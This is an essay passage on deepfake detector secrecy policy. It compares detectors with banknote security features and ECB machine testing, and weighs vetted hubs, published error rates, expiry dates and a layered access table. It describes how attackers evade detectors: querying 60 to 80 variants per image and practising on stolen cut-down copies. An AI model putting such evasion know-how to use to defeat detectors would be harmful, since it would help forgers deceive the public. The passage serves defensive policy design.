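Banknote features also fail separately. The Dutch central bank reasoned that if a forger had a one-in-1,000 chance of reproducing each of three independent features, the chance of reproducing all three was one in a billion. Independence is a fairly reasonable assumption for features as different as magnetic ink and a hologram. It is less reasonable for detectors trained on similar data, which may miss the same fakes. Three detectors that each miss one fake in ten would all miss the same fake only once in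 1,000 times if their errors were unrelated, but once in ten if they shared the same blind spot.

### Sharing weaker detectors and keeping the strongest

Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", a level of sharing between full secrecy and full release. If developers share too little, fewer researchers will work on detection and most defenders will fall behind. Under their plan, a few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, to check content that could affect millions of lives, investigate whole campaigns and compile aggregate statistics.

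Everyone else would depend on hubs, civil society organisations that vet the users in their networks. The hubs would offer weaker versions of the detectors as a monitored service with limited queries. They would have a reason to admit as many people as possible, but would lose their access if they vetted carelessly. A sufficiently harmful item would move up to better and better detectors.

Leibowicz and colleagues justify this caution by warning that each use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, particularly against attackers who can do original research. How much each use weakens the detector depends on what the attackers see. In the tests by Mamede and colleagues, attackers without a close copy of the detector needed its verdicts on 60 to 80 versions of each image. A platform that instantly removes whatever its detector flags gives attackers those verdicts, while an agency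 that rules on 20 clips a month, most of them not chosen by the attackers, reveals very little.

The plan's weak point is that it would give the hubs "weaker versions of these detectors". If the hubs' detector is a cut-down copy of the strong one, anyone who steals it can use it to practise evading the strong one. The hubs' detector should therefore be built from a different starting model and different data, just as ultraviolet ink is not a diluted form of a secret chemical.

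The hubs also have to keep operating. Leibowicz and colleagues gave First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with misinformation, as an example of a hub, but it closed in 2022.

### What each partial measure buys

An agency can publish its detector's error rates while keeping the model secret, which gives anyone it wrongly accuses a figure to challenge. But establishing those rates takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than 1%, the agency has to test about 300 genuine files with no false alarms. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000, and it needs a separate set for each language or type of recording.

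It still seems right to publish separate figures for each language, although a propagandist could also use them to find where the detector is weakest. A propagandist who works in Hausa can guess that a detector trained on English will perform poorly, while a Hausa-speaking editor who doesn't know this may trust a wrong answer.

Independent testing under secrecy addresses the suspicion that an agency is assessing its own work. The ECB already does something close to this for machines that check and reissue euro notes. The maker has to tell a national central bank which security features the machine checks and how. The bank then feeds the machine genuine notes, real counterfeits and imitations made for the test. The ECB's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types* requires the machine to accept no counterfeits and, if customers operate it, to reject at most 1% of the genuine notes.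 The ECB's public list of machines that passed, *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* (2026), gives the software version, the test date and the version of the test set, which had reached number 63 by May, but doesn't explain how any machine works.

A tester with a security clearance could study a detector's design, look for blind spots and publish only the results. But the design could then leak from the tester too. The results would also go out of date. The ECB warns that its results apply only to the counterfeit banknotes in its test set on the day of the test, and it renews the set about every two months. A tester of detectors would have to add fakes from new generators to its test set at least as often. Since no detector catches every fake, the tester should publish error rates instead of a simple pass.

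An expiry date would stop an agency from keeping a detector secret out of habit. The agency would have to publish the detector after, say, 12 months or persuade an overseer to extend the secrecy, much as the equities process requires a yearly review of undisclosed software flaws. The ECB's *Successfully tested types of banknote handling machine* shows the benefit of a fixed date. A machine drops off the list 12 months after its test unless it passes again, so nobody has to prove that it has become unreliable. However, that rule requires a new test rather than the disclosure of a secret.

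Delayed release particularly helps people harmed by a detector's verdict. If the agency archives each version, a defendant's expert could later run the disputed file through the exact detector that flagged it. But an opponent who knows the release date can plan around it. A detector's weights can also reveal information about its training examples, which matters if an intelligence service obtained some of them from a hostile state.

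Releasing an old detector when its successor is ready looks safer, and banknotes offer a precedent. Central banks introduced ultraviolet features for their own machines in the 1970s, and Dutch shops were using them by about 1985, according to de Heij. Central banks could tolerate this because their other secret features were unrelated to ultraviolet ink.

An agency can test whether it is in the same position before it releases its old detector. Its staff would use that detector to prepare fakes and count how many get past the new one. If far more get past than when staff prepare them with an unrelated public detector, the agency should keep the old one secret for longer. Building each generation differently enough to pass this test costs more and may mean giving up the best starting model.

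The agency should release an old detector as research material, not as a website where people check videos. Anlen and Wojciak argue that developers should withdraw tools they no longer maintain, because such tools produce false results. The agency could publish the code and weights with the date of the last test and a warning not to rely on them to decide whether a video is real.

### Who vetted access leaves out

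Vetted access would let newsrooms use a detector that the agency can't safely publish. But the more accounts the agency issues, the more likely it is that someone will steal one. If 500 newsrooms have accounts and each has a 1% chance of having its password stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 99%. The agency should therefore return only verdicts and limit daily checks. At 20 checks a day, a thief would need three or four days to test 60 to 80 versions of one image, and the agency could easily notice the run of near-copies. The same limit would also hinder honest fact-checkers in the week before an election.

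The people who most need an account are often the least likely to get one. Stray and colleagues observe that marginalised groups tend to lack forensic training and contacts in organisations that could check a file for them. A vetting body will probably ask for proof of employment or registration, which freelancers may not have and which some governments deny to journalists they dislike. It may also hesitate to admit anyone from a country whose security services could force them to hand over a password. That would exclude reporters in the places where official lies are hardest to challenge. The EU's rules for text detectors also favour verified experts, and give them a right of access only within the EU.

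An account doesn't solve every problem either. Anlen and Wojciak spoke to a fact-checker who couldn't use a voice detector because it required programming skills. Others have to pay for each check, or find that a cheap service raises its prices once they depend on it. People who handle sensitive files may avoid a service that doesn't explain how long it keeps them.

Unreliable internet connections are the hardest barrier to sharing a secret detector. Anlen and Wojciak recommend tools that work offline, but an agency that hands out copies of its detector to run on laptops can no longer keep it secret. Putting the detector in a sealed device would help, but an agency seems unlikely to send one to every small radio station. Offline users will probably have to make do with the published detectors.

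Without good detectors, people can struggle to tell real media from fake. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, with one tool labelling the original as manipulated. They got a conclusive answer only from the experts in WITNESS's rapid response group, who had better tools. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, but the group confirmed that it was authentic.

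Expert judgement mattered as well as access. Before Ghana's last general election, a detector wrongly flagged a recording of the president, and the group's analysts noticed the mistake. In Venezuela, a detector that compares a voice or face with known samples was no use in a local journalist's case, because there were too few public recordings of the journalist.

Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge the argument that giving good detectors only to wealthy countries is better than giving useless ones to everybody. The rapid response group's work suggests a way around this choice. A fact-checker can forward a file without an account, training or a fast connection, and the agency reveals only a verdict. This requires staff who know the languages and can answer within hours, and an agency that wants to keep its detector secret should pay for them.

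### One detector and one key, layer by layer

Suppose an agency has built a strong detector of cloned voices, and a provider watermarks its audio using one secret key. They could divide access as follows.

| Item | Who has it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's existence, purpose and error rates by language | Everyone | People can't request or challenge a check they don't know about |
| Findings on recordings of public importance, with the unedited file | Everyone | Others can look for their own evidence |
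| A weaker detector, built separately, that returns only verdicts | Vetted newsrooms and civil society groups, through hubs | A stolen account reveals little about the strong detector |
| Checks with the strong detector | A staffed desk that accepts files from hubs and their contacts | Grave cases get the best test, and opponents see few verdicts |
| The strong detector's weights, training data, starting model and error rates by generator | Its developers and an independent tester | Each of these helps people evade it |
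| A replaced version of the strong detector | Everyone, after the transfer test or when its secrecy expires | Outsiders can audit past verdicts |
| The watermarking algorithm and a fingerprint of the key | Everyone | Neither allows forgery without the key |
| A yes-or-no check for the watermark | Everyone, through the provider's server | A bare verdict barely helps a forger |
| A sealed watermark detector | Investigators with confidential files | They can check a file without showing it to the provider |
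| The key | The provider | Anyone else who held it could forge the mark |
| Split shares of the key | Three bodies in different countries | Old audio stays checkable if the provider closes |

The agency can also use the strong detector as an alarm, as central banks use their secret features. Each month it could run the strong detector on 1,000 recordings that the hubs' detector has passed as genuine, and keep the individual results to itself. If the strong detector has a false positive rate of 1%, it should flag about ten even if all the recordings are genuine. If it flags 30 one month, the hubs' detector has probably missed about 20 fakes, and the agency should replace that detector.

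If the replaced version fails the transfer test, publishing it would help people evade its successor, but repeatedly postponing its release would make the expiry date meaningless. An overseer may therefore have to decide the date. One extension of 12 months seems a fair limit, since it gives the developers time to build a successor that doesn't share the old weaknesses.

The provider has to keep the watermark key secret for as long as anybody might want to check the recordings it marked, because publishing even a retired key would let forgers mark genuine recordings from the period when it was in use. Dutch shops, by contrast, could start using ultraviolet features because checking for special ink doesn't enable a shopkeeper to print it.
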